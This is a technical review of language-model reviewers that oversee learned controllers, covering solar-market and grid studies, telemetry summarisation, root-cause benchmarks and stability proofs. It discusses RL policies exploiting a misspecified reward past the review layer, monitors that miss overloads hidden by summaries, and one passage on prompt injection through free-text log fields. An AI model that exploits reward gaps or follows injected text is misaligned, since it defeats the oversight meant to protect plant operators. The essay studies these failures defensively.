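| Policy | Hours audited | Audited actions revised | Change in daily reward | Change in action jitter | Change in artificial liquidity (MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 34.4% | 96.1% | −0.094 | +0.022 | −0.007 |
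| SAC | 34.2% | 96.6% | −0.062 | −0.029 | +0.007 |
| DQN | 37.2% | 95.8% | −0.277 | −0.018 | +0.011 |

Daily rewards were around −22 to −23, so the losses were slight. Jitter, the average hour-to-hour change in the action, fell by about a fifth for SAC and a sixth for DQN, but rose by more than a third for PPO, which had the steadiest actions to begin with. Artificial liquidity fell by 5% for PPO and rose by 11% for SAC and 8% for DQN.

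Artificial liquidity rose even though the layer should make actions more cautious, probably because the layer raised the average liquidity share for all three policies, for example from 0.43 to 0.47 for SAC. The violation rate also rose slightly for all three, but it is a poor measure at night, when there is no verified supply and backing even a small share of a false report counts as a 100% violation.

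The Auditor can't have caused all of these effects. It revised about a third of PPO's actions, but the executed action differed from PPO's original in 98.7% of hours. The Planner's bounds must account for the other two thirds, although some of those changes were tiny, such as raising a reward share from 0.049 to 0.050. A run with the Planner alone would have separated the effects of the two roles. The protocol also describes a rule-based Planner and Auditor with the same triggers, but the paper gives no results for it.

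### Why a 96% revision rate is weak evidence of judgement

The 96% revision rate doesn't show whether the Auditor can tell sound actions from unsound ones, because the study didn't test it on actions known to be safe. A reviewer that rejected every action would have a rate of 100%. The Auditor's rate would be impressive if nearly all the audited actions were unsound. If half were sound, the Auditor would have wrongly rejected at least 46 of every 100 actions, or 92% of the sound ones. Ou and colleagues leave safe-action tests and false-rejection rates to future work. Such a test is fairly easy in a simulator, which can run the same hour twice, once with the original action and once with the revised one.

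In the logs, the Auditor revised 83 to 89% of the audited actions from the riskier policies, which were trained without the physics penalty, and about 96% of those from the safer policies. This is discouraging, because a discerning reviewer should revise the riskier policies' actions more often. But the two groups of policies set off different mixes of triggers, so the difference may not reflect the Auditor's judgment alone.

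The harm from a reviewer's false rejections can outweigh the benefit of its correct decisions. The best evidence is indirect because it concerns language-model agents, not controllers. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small critic to predict when an agent would fail at its task. Given one example from a failing run and one from a successful run, the critic ranked the failing one as riskier about 94% of the time. When the critic expected failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. One agent answered 64% of a set of questions correctly without the critic and at most 38.5% with it.

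A short formula accounts for this:

change in success rate = *p* × *r* − (1 − *p*) × *d*

Here *p* is the share of tasks the agent fails without review, *r* is the share of those failures that the reviewer turns into successes, and *d* is the share of the agent's successes that the reviewer turns into failures. In a pilot on simulated household tasks, Vasudev and colleagues estimated *p* at 89%, *r* at 12% and *d* at 56%, which gives a gain in success rate of about 4.5 percentage points. If the same reviewer were used with an agent that failed only half the time, and *r* and *d* stayed the same, it would lower the success rate by 22 percentage points.

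A reviewer that intervenes too much can therefore do the most harm to a controller that already works well. Adapting the formula to the solar market would require counting the bad hours the Auditor improved and the good hours it made worse, and the study reports neither count.

### Why review did not repair the reward

Removing the physics penalty raised artificial liquidity far more than the reviewers lowered it. These are averages over the three policies, in MWh per simulated day:

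| | Without reviewers | With reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the physics penalty | 0.115 | 0.118 |
| Trained without it | 0.201 | 0.190 |

The reviewers removed about an eighth of the increase. Most of the reduction came from the PPO policy, whose artificial liquidity fell from 0.224 to 0.198, while the SAC and DQN policies barely changed. Without the penalty, the training reward rose from about −22.6 to 0.3. Much of this rise occurred because the formula no longer subtracts a penalty and so gives the same behaviour a higher score, though Ou and colleagues treat it as a gain in reward at the expense of safety.

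The misspecified reward affected the policies' behaviour in every hour. Average liquidity shares were between 0.40 and 0.52 with the penalty and between 0.76 and 0.85 without it. The Auditor reviewed fewer than 30% of the hours, and its revisions were never used in training, so the policy's weights stayed the same after each correction. The Planner's bounds covered every hour but were too loose to prevent the exploit, since final liquidity shares still reached about 0.90.

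The triggers made matters worse because they led to fewer reviews of the riskier policies. These policies, trained without the penalty, settled on high liquidity shares and stayed there, so their jitter was about a quarter of the other policies'. The soft trigger's condition held in 5 to 8% of hours for the riskier policies, compared with 17 to 23% for the safer ones. The hard triggers fired about as often as before, since they depend on the market and not on the action.

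A better trigger could add up the suspicious supply that the policy backs and call the Auditor when the total passes a limit. *Uncertainty-Aware Sequential Decision Rules* includes such cumulative triggers, and a steady exploit would set one off. But a designer who can calculate that total can also put it back into the reward, and doing so reduced artificial liquidity much more than the Auditor did.

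### Models with more or less authority

The Auditor can replace an action with any other the market allows. Other designs give the language model a narrower choice or use it at a different point in the process. In *Large Language Model Guided Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump Control* (Demirel, Fernengel and colleagues), a model chooses among trained heat-pump policies. *Bridging Clinical Knowledge and Reinforcement Learning in Automated Insulin Delivery* (Lops, Ramdan and colleagues) adds an advisory model to an insulin-dosing policy. *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) uses models to plan recovery from faults in process plants. In *LLM-Enhanced Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-in-the-Loop Calibration* (Tu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a model scores the operation of a power grid while the policy is still learning. All four tests took place in simulation.

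| Design | Language models | What they may change | What overrides them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat pump (Demirel and colleagues) | One per run | Which of four policies acts, or a blend of two | One of the policies (PPO) takes over after invalid replies; nothing overrides a valid choice |
| Insulin (Lops and colleagues) | One, fine-tuned | A suggested dose, which a fixed formula blends with the policy's dose | Coded limits on insulin |
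| Process plant (Vyas and colleagues) | One per run, in two roles | Recovery plans, pump and valve commands, or controller targets | Simulation, coded checks and a safety fallback |
| Power grid (Tu and colleagues) | One | Part of the training reward | A human expert, who can correct scores or the scoring instructions |

None of these designs combines the votes of different models, but *Accelerating Quantum Materials Characterization* (2026) uses a committee of language models to audit an automated planner of physics measurements. The committee can choose only from options that have already passed numerical checks, and it can't alter the planner's calculations.

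A short list of options like this limits the damage a model can do, but a bad choice can still reduce performance. Every five minutes, each of the four heat-pump policies proposes an action, and the model picks one or blends two. GPT-4.1, choosing one policy at a time, achieved an average daily reward of 232.7, which is 5.1% higher than the 221.4 achieved by PPO, the best single policy. On ten matched days, the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from about 5 to 18 points. Two small open models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, scored 208.4 and 204.5, both worse than PPO alone. The fallback didn't prevent this because it responds only to invalid replies, and these models made valid but poor choices.

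The prompt also lists the immediate reward each proposed action would earn. Without a comparison against a program that simply picks the action with the highest reward, it is hard to know how much GPT-4.1's judgement added. Demirel and colleagues tested a single building model. They trained the four policies without tuning each one, so a better-tuned policy might also close the gap.

The insulin advisor directly affects the dose, despite its name. The policy acts alone only when its own range of likely doses is narrow and the advisor's dose is almost identical. Otherwise, the advisor's dose has a weight of 50% in the blended dose, or 60% when the policy's range is wide. Coded limits on the blended dose then stop insulin when blood glucose falls below 90 mg/dL and restrict how quickly the dose can change.

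Adding the advisor to the policy and coded limits raised average time in the target glucose range from 71.8% to 86.0% across ten virtual adults, but some patients did worse. One patient's time in range fell from 94.4% to 77.0%. Another's time with dangerously low glucose rose from 0.3% to 11.3% even though the coded limits were active; stopping the pump doesn't remove insulin it has already delivered.

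Language understanding probably did not produce the gain. Lops and colleagues trained the advisor on doses from a straight-line formula, 0.05 × (glucose − 100), plus random noise. The prompt mentions meals and the time of day, but neither affected the training doses. Ordinary code could apply the same formula. The advisor also raised total insulin from 49.6 to 56.9 units a day, which Lops and colleagues acknowledge may explain part of the improvement. The policy it improved on had trained for only about 7,680 steps, compared with a million for each policy that GPT-4.1 chose among.

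The process-plant design has the strongest override, because it tests every proposal before the plant carries it out. A Planning Agent chooses a route back to normal operation, and an Action Agent turns it into commands. Code then simulates the result and checks it against the plant's limits. If a proposal fails, the models receive feedback and try again. After too many failures, a safety system or fixed fallback takes over. The underlying controllers use hand-written logic and standard feedback formulas, so the design provides indirect evidence about learned policies.

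Vyas and colleagues ran each fault ten times. On a liquid-mixing unit with five kinds of fault, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all 50 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 41. On a chemical reactor with three kinds of fault, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in 28 of 30 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 23. Mistakes could pass from one role in the pipeline to the next. When a sensor failed, GPT-4o-mini often chose a bypass that the plant didn't need, and the Action Agent then carried out the wrong plan without error.

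Whether feedback helped depended on the language model. With the reactor's cooling valve stuck, GPT-4o-mini succeeded in four of ten runs, and further attempts didn't fix any of the other six. GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in every run, typically after about two further attempts. With both models, the checks kept bad proposals from reaching the simulated plant, but the checks depend on a plant model that already includes the fault. Vyas and colleagues note that a truly novel fault can't be simulated in advance.

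The power-grid design is the only one of these that lets the language model influence what the policy learns. At intervals during training, the model scores how well the grid is running, and the program adds that score to the ordinary reward until the next score arrives. When a score looks doubtful, such as a mild score despite serious violations, a human expert can correct it or rewrite the scoring instructions. The finished policy runs without a language model. This design could in principle repair a misspecified reward, which the solar market's Auditor could not do. It could also damage a sound reward, because a bad score shapes the policy itself, whereas a bad audit affects one hour's action and its consequences.

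The main measure was the share of operating limits, such as those on voltage and line load, that the grid broke. On a standard test grid with 30 connection points, this share fell from 7.41% to 4.26% with the model's scores, and to 2.53% when human corrections were added. On a grid with 118 connection points, it fell much less, from 9.61% to 9.33% with the model's scores and 8.29% with human corrections as well. Adding human corrections also raised operating costs by about 10% on the small grid and 25% on the large one, compared with using the model's scores alone.

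Tu and colleagues used only one random seed and ten test days, and they don't report how often the expert stepped in. The ordinary reward already penalized limit violations, so raising those penalties alone might have achieved a similar trade-off between cost and safety, but the study doesn't include that comparison.

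## How operating data reach the reviewers

A language model that reviews a controller usually reads a summary generated by ordinary code and seldom has access to the plant or the policy's weights. The summary contains counters, averages, percentiles, a list of events and perhaps some past decisions. Even a very capable model can't take account of anything the summary omits, such as the contents of the traffic in the network-defence system of Jamshidi and colleagues.

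There is so much operating data that reviewers need some kind of summary. Gopal and Krishnan (2026), in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, used OpenRCA, a public collection of failures in online services, where the task is to work out which component failed, why and when. Half an hour of its recordings takes up about 2 gigabytes, far more than a language model can read at once.

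Process plants keep more varied records. Vyas and colleagues' data store holds sensor and actuator readings, alarms, batch logs and the output of fault detectors, along with piping diagrams and operating limits. Prewritten database queries select the small part that goes into the prompt.

### From recordings to a prompt

The code first chooses a time window. A short window may miss the start of a slow problem, and any window may start during an earlier one. In OpenRCA's half-hour windows, the first readings were often already abnormal, probably because of the previous fault. Gopal and Krishnan instructed GPT-5.2 to favour the component whose trouble started earliest. On one set of 78 cases, 53% of the start times it gave were on the edge of the window, where no fault could have begun. Deleting that instruction cut the share to 15% and raised the number of fully correct answers from 11 to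 19, though this was a single run.

Aggregation then replaces hundreds of readings with a mean, a total or a percentile, and selection picks out the incidents worth describing. Gopal and Krishnan kept only the readings that crossed a threshold, which for some metrics was that day's 95th percentile. This threshold adapts to each metric, but a fault lasting more than 72 minutes (5% of the day) helps raise the threshold used to detect it. The filter seems to have lost little. In 69 of 70 cases the faulty component still had at least one reading in the selected data, and in 65 it had one within a minute of the fault's start.

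Abnormal readings don't always come from the component that caused the problem. *Root Cause Analysis Method Based on Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system that initially found the cause in 23.75% of cases. Selecting the components with abnormal metrics raised this only to 28.50%. Following the recorded chain of calls between services raised it to 41.75%, and further changes raised it to 48.25%.

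Finally, the code turns the selected data into text, a table or a plot, and long series may need thinning to fit. *TS-Skill* (2026), a test of questions about time series, reduces any series longer than 256 points to 256 evenly spaced points before writing it as text. A day of one-minute readings has 1,440 points, so the text would include fewer than one reading in five, and a two-minute overload would probably fall between the included readings.

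### Two traces with the same summary

Suppose a program records the backlog of requests at a network's central controller every six seconds for ten minutes, which gives 100 readings. A backlog above 100 requests counts as dangerous.

- Trace A has 90 readings of 10 and 10 readings of 30.
- Trace B has 90 readings of 6, 7 readings of 30 and 3 consecutive readings of 150.

The 100 readings in each trace add up to 1,200, so both traces have a mean of 12. When the readings are sorted from lowest to highest, the 95th is 30 in both traces. A summary that gives only the mean and the 95th percentile is therefore identical for both, although trace B contains about 18 seconds of dangerous overload. The 95th percentile doesn't depend on how high the top five readings go, and lower readings elsewhere in trace B cancel the overload's effect on the mean.

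| Statistic | Trace A | Trace B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 12 | 12 |
| 95th percentile | 30 | 30 |
| Median | 10 | 6 |
| 99th percentile | 30 | 150 |
| Maximum | 30 | 150 |
| Longest time above 100 | 0 s | 18 s |

Adding the median would make matters worse, because trace B would look calmer. The 99th percentile shows the overload in a ten-minute window but would not in an hour-long one, where three readings are only 0.5% of the total. The maximum shows the overload in a window of any length, but a single faulty reading can produce the same value. The longest time above the limit is the most useful addition here, because it distinguishes a single odd reading from a sustained problem.

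A reviewer can't tell from these statistics what caused the overload. To find out, the reviewer needs the raw readings from about a minute either side of the peak and the policies' actions over the same period. If the switches started dropping traffic before the backlog rose, their own defence may have caused the overload, but if they started afterwards, they were probably responding to it. The two cases call for different edits to the rules, but the ten-minute totals could be the same in both.

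Jamshidi and colleagues' routine reports the upper tail of the queue lengths, so it might well reveal an overload like this one. But it reports delays as percentiles, so a short spike in delay could go unnoticed.

### Reading numbers and plots

The evidence on how well language models read operating data is indirect, because it comes from software incidents and general questions about time series, not from learned controllers.

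*ARFBench* (Xie, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) contains 750 multiple-choice questions about measurements from 63 real incidents at Datadog, a company that sells monitoring software. GPT-5 answered 56.4% correctly from numbers written as text and 62.7% from plots. With plots, GPT-5.4 scored 61.3%, Gemini 3 Pro 58.1% and Claude Opus 4.6 54.8%. Two Datadog specialists averaged 72.7% on a quarter of the questions. On the simplest questions, which asked only whether anything was abnormal, GPT-5 scored 82.0% with plots, less than the 84.7% it would have scored by always giving the most common answer.

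Models can also report problems that don't exist. In *Detect, Explain, Interpret*, Stanzione, Barbe and colleagues (2026) made 215 recordings of a storage system, each covering 171 metrics over about 18 hours. They deliberately caused failures in all but 83 runs. They then gave five language models statistical features, plots or written descriptions of the plots. Most of the models reported an anomaly every time, even in the undisturbed runs, so a reviewer like this would find something to fix even when nothing had gone wrong. The best model for each task named an affected metric in only 4% of cases and got the timing right in only 12%.

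*MMTS-BENCH* (Yin, Liu and Nan, 2026) found that language models do worse on local features of a time series than on global ones. This is a serious weakness in a reviewer of controllers, because a short overload is a local feature.

### Adding analysis code

Models answer numerical questions much more accurately when code handles the arithmetic. In *T-SMART*, Delgado, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on questions with numerical answers, such as the standard deviation of a series. The model either worked out the answer from the numbers itself or only sorted the question by type and left the calculation to fixed code. The share of answers within 10% of the correct value was 29.5 percentage points higher with the code.

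With the fixed code, the system scored 36.4 points lower than the model alone on 22 questions about slopes. When a question matched none of the programmed calculations, the system fell back on the model. It scored 48.3% and 32.9% on two sets with many such questions. In separate tests, an agent that chose its own tools had scored 71% and 97% on the same two sets.

A model that writes its own analysis code is more flexible. Rechtorík, Dušek and Kasner (2026), in *Can LLM Coding Agents Reason About Time Series?*, compared models that received the numbers as text, models that could only query them with code, and models that could do both:

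| Model | Test | Text | Code | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | TimeSeriesExam | 65.3% | 70.4% | 78.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | TSFU | 55.6% | 63.0% | 65.6% |
| qwen3-next-80b | TimeSeriesExam | 63.5% | 56.4% | 68.1% |

Both tests are multiple-choice, and guessing would score about 40% on TimeSeriesExam and 29% on TSFU. Code alone lowered the scores of qwen3-next-80b, which was weaker at programming. Code's advantage for gpt-oss-120b may be slightly inflated, because a length limit cut off 26.8% of its text-only answers on TimeSeriesExam. Models with code usually chose a suitable statistical test but sometimes misread the result. Text alone did best on TSFU's questions about abrupt changes. For a short stretch of data, giving the reviewer both the numbers and a way to analyse them looks like the safest choice.

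### Finding causes in operating logs

Even when they can write and run code, models often fail to find the cause of a fault. *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested general coding agents on recordings of failures. Codex with GPT-5.5 found the cause in 44.9% of OpenRCA cases and 57.4% of cases from RCAEval, another public collection. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 found it in 25.9% and 27.8%.

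In one failure, the agent blamed a network-error counter because it had jumped the most, although that counter was always noisy under load. The real cause was an overloaded processor in another component, whose readings had risen only modestly from near zero. An engineer at a large cloud company once made much the same mistake, blaming a fall in database sessions from 391 to 52 when the cause was a component whose processor use had risen from 1.6% to 98%.

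Models answer much more accurately when they have knowledge of the particular system. Huang and colleagues added tools and lessons from earlier diagnoses, and average accuracy across four models rose from 36.1% to 59.0%. Gopal and Krishnan found that, with GPT-5.2, rules drawn from failures on one installation raised the share of fully correct answers on a sister installation from 14.1% to 35.9%.

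Whether the data were raw or preselected made less difference. Across four sets of cases, an agent running code on the raw recordings got 11 to 29% of cases fully right, while Gopal and Krishnan's system, working from preselected readings without those rules, got 14 to 35%. The comparison is rough because the two systems also differed in their instructions and tools.

Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) contains 59 snapshots of faults in large computer systems, which models investigate with typed commands. A model scores zero on an attempt if it misses any true cause, and it loses points for naming false ones. Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47% at the launch in May 2026, and GPT-5.6 Sol has since taken the lead on Artificial Analysis' results page with 56.2%. Longer investigations weren't more accurate. In the launch results, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 rounds of investigation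 per task and scored 30%, while GPT-5.5 averaged 31 and scored 46%.

### Wrong, skewed and hostile data

A reviewer who reads a summary correctly can still be misled if the data behind it are wrong. If a backlog counter freezes at 12, the mean, the maximum and every percentile are also 12, and the network appears stable. Gopal and Krishnan's code would hide this fault if the counter had been stuck since midnight, because it drops metrics that stay constant all day, which normally carry no information. Jamshidi and colleagues assume that their counters are trustworthy and do not study falsified ones.

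Accurate measurements can also mislead when the mix of traffic changes. Suppose 50 of 1,000 requests fail in an hour, a rate of 5%. In the next hour, thousands of devices fetch a routine update and add 9,000 successful requests. If 50 requests fail again, the rate falls to 0.5%, although the problem is as big as before. Jamshidi and colleagues acknowledge that hostile traffic could also shift their aggregates and so change the edits that the language models propose.

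Free-text fields such as log messages, device names and maintenance notes can expose a language model to prompt injection, because outsiders may have written some of the text. The model receives that text in the same stream of tokens as its instructions, so it may follow a sentence that it should have treated as data.

A summary made only of numbers, with labels fixed by the designers, closes this route because outsiders can't insert text. It doesn't help with a frozen counter or a diluted failure rate, since wrong or unrepresentative numbers still fit the format. It also discards useful context, such as the showers that caused the odd humidity readings in the Madrid house. Designers should at least keep their own description of each metric. On *ARFBench*, GPT-5's score fell from 62.7% to 56.3% without such descriptions.

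Adding reviewers doesn't recover data that a summary leaves out. If five different models all receive a mean of 12 and a 95th percentile of 30, none of them can detect the overload in trace B, even if they all agree. Different models may correct one another's misreadings of a summary, but they all lack the data it omits, which is one source of statistical dependence between reviewers. The same applies to role pipelines such as the network-defence system, where the Critic and the Red-Team start from the same evidence. If that evidence omits an overload, the stress tests are unlikely to target one.

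### Remedies and their limits

Independent sensors can expose faulty readings. If a heat pump's compressor is reported as off but the electricity meter shows 2 kilowatts, one reading is probably wrong, though the disagreement doesn't show which. Sensors that share a cable, clock or power supply may also fail together. Extra sensors also wouldn't correct the diluted failure rate, because they would all measure the same traffic correctly.

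With access to raw data, a reviewer can check a suspicious number. *TSQueryBench* (2026) has language models judge written explanations directly against the original series, because comparing an explanation with a reference text doesn't verify its numbers. But the reviewer still has to find the relevant data. Gopal and Krishnan observed that an agent with access to all the recordings often failed to examine every file and tended to settle on the first anomaly it detected. Raw logs also expose the reviewer to free text that a numeric summary excludes.

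Code is the most dependable way to find a danger that engineers can define in advance. A few lines can calculate each queue's longest time above the limit and put it in every summary. Code is less reliable when nobody knows what the danger will look like. Stanzione and colleagues also ran 18 conventional anomaly detectors on their storage recordings, and three of the best performers did hardly better than chance at identifying which metrics the fault had affected.

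Designers can test both the reviewers and the summary routine. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) removes particular kinds of information from the operating records of AI agents and measures which diagnoses remain possible. Designers of a controller could run recorded overloads through their summary routine and check that each one is still visible in the output. Traces A and B would be a good first test, but such tests cover only the kinds of incident someone thought to include.

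## What reviewers can and cannot establish about a controller

Even complete and accurate data cannot settle some questions about a controller, because they describe past operation and a review usually concerns the future. Suppose a language model proposes a new rule for the Brussels heat pump, under which the compressor may not run above 0.5 between 22:00 and 06:00 so that the neighbours can sleep. Before accepting the rule, an engineer might want reviewers to confirm seven claims about it, but a reviewer's opinion is enough to establish very few of them.

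| Claim | What can settle it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| The edit is well formed | Computation: a parser checks format, units and range | Whether the value is a sensible one |
| It obeys a written rule | Computation if the rule is in code, reading if it is in prose | What a vague rule means |
| It conflicts with no other rule | Computation: a program searches for situations that no action can satisfy | Conflicts with rules nobody wrote down |
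| It serves the stated aim | Reading, backed by simulation | Whether the stated aim is what people want |
| The closed loop stays stable | Proof, for a given model of the house | Whether the model fits the house |
| No reachable state is unsafe | Proof, for a given model and a given definition of "unsafe" | Whether both fit the house |
| Rare failures stay below a given rate | Simulation with enough runs, or a proof about probabilities | Whether real frosts are as rare as simulated ones |

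(The closed loop is the controller and the house together, each reacting to the other.)

Code checks formats, written limits and conflicts more reliably than a reader does. Suppose an older rule requires a compressor level of at least 0.7 whenever the room is below 17 °C, and a newer one requires a level below 0.7 at 03:00. If the room is at 16.8 °C at 03:00, no level satisfies both. A careful reader would notice this if these were the only two rules, but 60 rules form 1,770 pairs, and some conflicts appear only when three rules apply at once. An SMT solver can search all the combinations. It looks for values that satisfy a set of formulas and can often show that none exist. A language model can call the solver and report the result, which is much better evidence than the model's own reading of the rules.

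Language models that read have an advantage over solvers in judging whether an edit serves its aim. If the neighbours object to the compressor's starts rather than its speed, a speed cap won't address their complaints. A model that reads those complaints could detect the problem, but no solver could. The written aim can also be wrong, as with the solar market's reward without the physics penalty, and an edit that serves it perfectly can then do harm.

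Simulation can refute a claim of stability or safety but not confirm it. One simulated night in which the pipes freeze is enough to reject the cap, but even a thousand mild nights would not show that it is safe in a frost. Runs without a failure lower the highest plausible failure rate, but slowly. *ControlHarbor* (Wei, Ali and colleagues, 2026) calculates that 40 such runs are still compatible with a failure rate of 7.2%.

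### A language model as supervisor

Control engineers have long had methods for proving stability, and Du and Chan try to extend them to controllers that a language model supervises. In their model, the language model picks a set of parameters *θ* at intervals. These may be targets, limits, thresholds or gains (numbers that set how strongly a controller reacts). A fast inner controller then computes each command *u* from the current state *x*:

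*u* = *κ*(*x*; *θ*)

The parameters stay fixed until the next successful call, so a failed call simply leaves the old ones in place. A wrong answer is more dangerous, because the controller uses it. Du and Chan write the chosen parameters as *θ* = *θ\** + *δ*, where *θ\** is the ideal choice and *δ* is the language model's error. If the controller responds smoothly enough to its parameters, the error disturbs the command by a limited amount:

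change in *u* ≤ *L* × size of *δ*

Here *L* is a constant that depends on the controller. We also need input-to-state stability. A system has this property if the effect of its starting point fades with time and it then stays within a distance of its target that depends on the size of the disturbances. Small disturbances cause only small lasting deviations, and without disturbances the system settles at the target.

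If the loop with ideal parameters is input-to-state stable, and large errors by the language model are provably rare or impossible, the whole system stays near its target. How near depends on the size of the errors and the time between calls to the model. Du and Chan call this "a design template, not a theorem", because designers have to establish the conditions for each application. They found almost no work that does this.

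One condition is harder to meet than it looks. In a very simple model of a house, each command *u* adds directly to the temperature error *x*, so the next error is *x* + *u*. The language model picks a target offset *θ*, and the controller applies *u* = *θ* − *x*. The ideal offset is 0. If the language model picks 2, the house ends up two degrees too warm and stays there, which is the sort of limited damage the template describes.

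Now suppose the language model picks a gain *θ* instead, and the controller applies *u* = −*θx*. The ideal gain is 1, which removes the whole error in one step. A gain of 2.5 turns an error of one degree too cold into 1.5 degrees too warm, then 2.25 degrees too cold, and the error reaches about 58 degrees after ten steps. The gain is off by only 1.5 throughout, but the effect on the command is 1.5 × *x*, which grows with the state, so no fixed *L* covers every state. A real compressor would reach its limits long before that and swing between them. Clipping the gain to between 0.5 and 1.5 would solve the problem in this model house, but an engineer has to know how the house responds in order to choose that range.

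A plausible wrong answer can also be a large error, because plausibility depends on the text, while *δ* is a difference between numbers. A model might correctly explain that the compressor needs ten minutes' rest between starts and then write "10" in a field that the code reads as seconds, making the rest period one-sixtieth of what it should be.

Engineers cannot tell how large a language model's error is from the model's confidence. According to Du and Chan, a model can be just as confident when it is wrong, and they consider bounding its error the field's most important open theoretical problem. Conformal prediction is a partial remedy that uses past cases to calibrate when a planner should defer to someone else. If new cases resemble the past ones, it can limit how often the planner is wrong, but it does not limit the size of each error.

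### Why approving each setting separately is not enough

Even perfect reviews of individual settings can miss an unstable sequence of them. Take a system whose state is a pair of numbers, and two possible settings that update the pair at each step:

*A*₁ = [[0, 2], [0, 0]] changes (*a*, *b*) to (2*b*, 0)

*A*₂ = [[0, 0], [2, 0]] changes (*a*, *b*) to (0, 2*a*)

Under *A*₁ alone, any starting pair becomes (0, 0) within two steps. The same is true of *A*₂. But if the system starts at (1, 0) and alternates between them, beginning with *A*₂, it goes through these states:

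(1, 0) → (0, 2) → (4, 0) → (0, 8) → (16, 0)

The nonzero component quadruples every two steps and passes a million after twenty. Reviewers who tested *A*₁ and *A*₂ separately would be right to call each one stable, but their tests would not cover alternating between the two. The stress tests of Jamshidi and colleagues have the same gap, since they compare the current and edited rules in separate runs and don't test the change from one to the other.

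Waiting fixes the problem here. If each setting stays in force for at least two steps, the state reaches zero before the next change. Nakamura, Ito and Ishii (2026), in *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts*, give a general formula for the wait. Suppose that under any one controller, and without disturbances, a deviation after *t* steps is at most *κρᵗ* times its original size. (This *κ* is a number, not Du and Chan's control law.) *κ* allows for temporary growth, and *ρ*, which is below 1, for the eventual decline. The minimum wait *τ* must then satisfy:

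*τ* > log *κ* / log(1/*ρ*)

The two matrices satisfy the condition with *κ* = 8 and *ρ* = 1/4, which gives 1.5, so two whole steps are enough.

Nakamura and colleagues enforce the wait with a few lines of code that ignore any proposed change until the time is up. Their proof holds for every sequence of proposals, so the guarantee holds even if the language model chooses badly, which makes it very useful for a review layer. The proof assumes that engineers have shown every candidate controller to be stable on its own, with known *κ* and *ρ*, and that disturbances have a known maximum.

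A longer wait also tightens the guarantee. With the same *κ* and *ρ*, the proven limit on the lasting effect of disturbances is 17 times the single-controller limit for a two-step wait and about 10 times for a three-step wait.

When engineers don't know in advance which candidates are stable, the interval can also help them detect a destabilizing controller. *Online Learning for Supervisory Switching Control* (2026) makes the interval long enough for the measurements to expose one.

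The required wait grows if the policy keeps learning between rule changes, as it does in the network-defence system. Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, study AI agents that reconfigure controllers during operation. For their setting, the average time between switches must exceed:

ln *ν* / (*γ* − *s*)

*γ* is the rate at which deviations shrink under a fixed controller, *s* is how much continued learning reduces that rate, and *ν* is the largest factor by which a switch can raise the measure of deviation. With invented but reasonable values of *ν* = 2 and *γ* = 0.1 per hour, a controller that isn't learning needs about 7 hours between switches. A controller whose learning halves the rate needs about 14 hours.

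Delays reduce the margin in much the same way. Eslami and Yu therefore count learning, delay and switching against a single stability margin. If one agent sets the learning speed and another the frequency of rule changes, neither can confirm stability from its own part of the system. The formula gives a sufficient condition, so a system that violates it may still be stable. Eslami and Yu also acknowledge that the constants are hard to estimate when a language model makes the decisions.

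Even with a waiting time between edits, a single approved rule can switch a controller back and forth. A mask that forbids dropping traffic when the backlog exceeds 40 might turn on at 41, off at 39 and on again a step later. The usual remedy is hysteresis, which sets separate thresholds for turning the mask on and off. If the mask turns on at 40 and stays on until the backlog falls to 30, and the backlog changes by at most four requests per step, it has to stay on for at least three steps.

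### Shields, barrier functions and model checking

A stable controller can still take the plant through a dangerous state on its way to the target. Engineers can rule this out in several ways, all of which rely on a model of the plant.

A **shield** is a program between the policy and the plant that replaces dangerous actions. To build one, engineers calculate in advance the set of states from which some sequence of actions can always keep the plant safe. Unlike an ordinary mask, a shield looks ahead and allows an action only if the plant will still be in that set afterwards. With a good model of insulin, for example, a shield would have stopped the insulin pump earlier than its coded limits did.

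Some shields enforce written constraints instead. Du and Chan describe a monitor that translates a user's safety constraints into temporal logic, a notation for the order and timing of events, and vetoes any action by a language-model agent that would violate them. The monitor does not protect against dangers that the constraints leave out.

A **control barrier function** does a similar job for quantities that change continuously. Engineers choose a function *h* that is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of the safe region. A filter then allows only commands that keep *h* from falling too fast, with a stricter limit nearer the edge. If the policy's command breaks the limit, the filter substitutes the nearest command that satisfies it.

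Suppose the temperature in a house must never fall below 17 °C. Here *h* is the temperature minus 17, and it may fall by at most half its current value per hour. At 19 °C the house may cool by 1 °C an hour, at 17.2 °C by 0.1 °C an hour, and at 17 °C not at all.

The guarantee requires an accurate thermometer, a correct model of how the compressor affects the temperature, and an available command that satisfies the limit at every moment. In a severe frost the house may cool even at full power, and then no such command exists. The night-time cap of 0.5 would make this more likely. An edit to one rule can therefore invalidate a safety proof that depended on full power being available, so the proof needs rechecking even if the filter's code is unchanged.

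In **model checking**, a program explores every state that a simplified model can reach and checks a formula such as "a stopped compressor never restarts within ten minutes". If the formula fails, the program returns a sequence of events that violates it for an engineer to examine.

The checker can work without analysing the neural network if it allows the policy to take any action the rules permit. A result proved this way holds for every policy that follows the rules, including the same policy after further training. However, this method also produces false alarms about actions that the real policy would never choose. Another difficulty is the number of states. Four switches with queues of 0 to 100 requests each already have about 104 million combinations of queue lengths, so engineers usually have to group states or leave out detail.

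### How well language models design controllers

Recent models are good at control engineering, though a high score can come from an easy test. *Benchmarking and Reasoning Distillation of Large Language Models for Feedback Controller Design* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on designing controllers for 132 simulated systems, with three attempts at each task and feedback after every attempt. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 94.8% of trials, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 90.4%, GLM-5.2 in 82.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 58.0%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 55.1% and Qwen3.5-397B in 50.0%.

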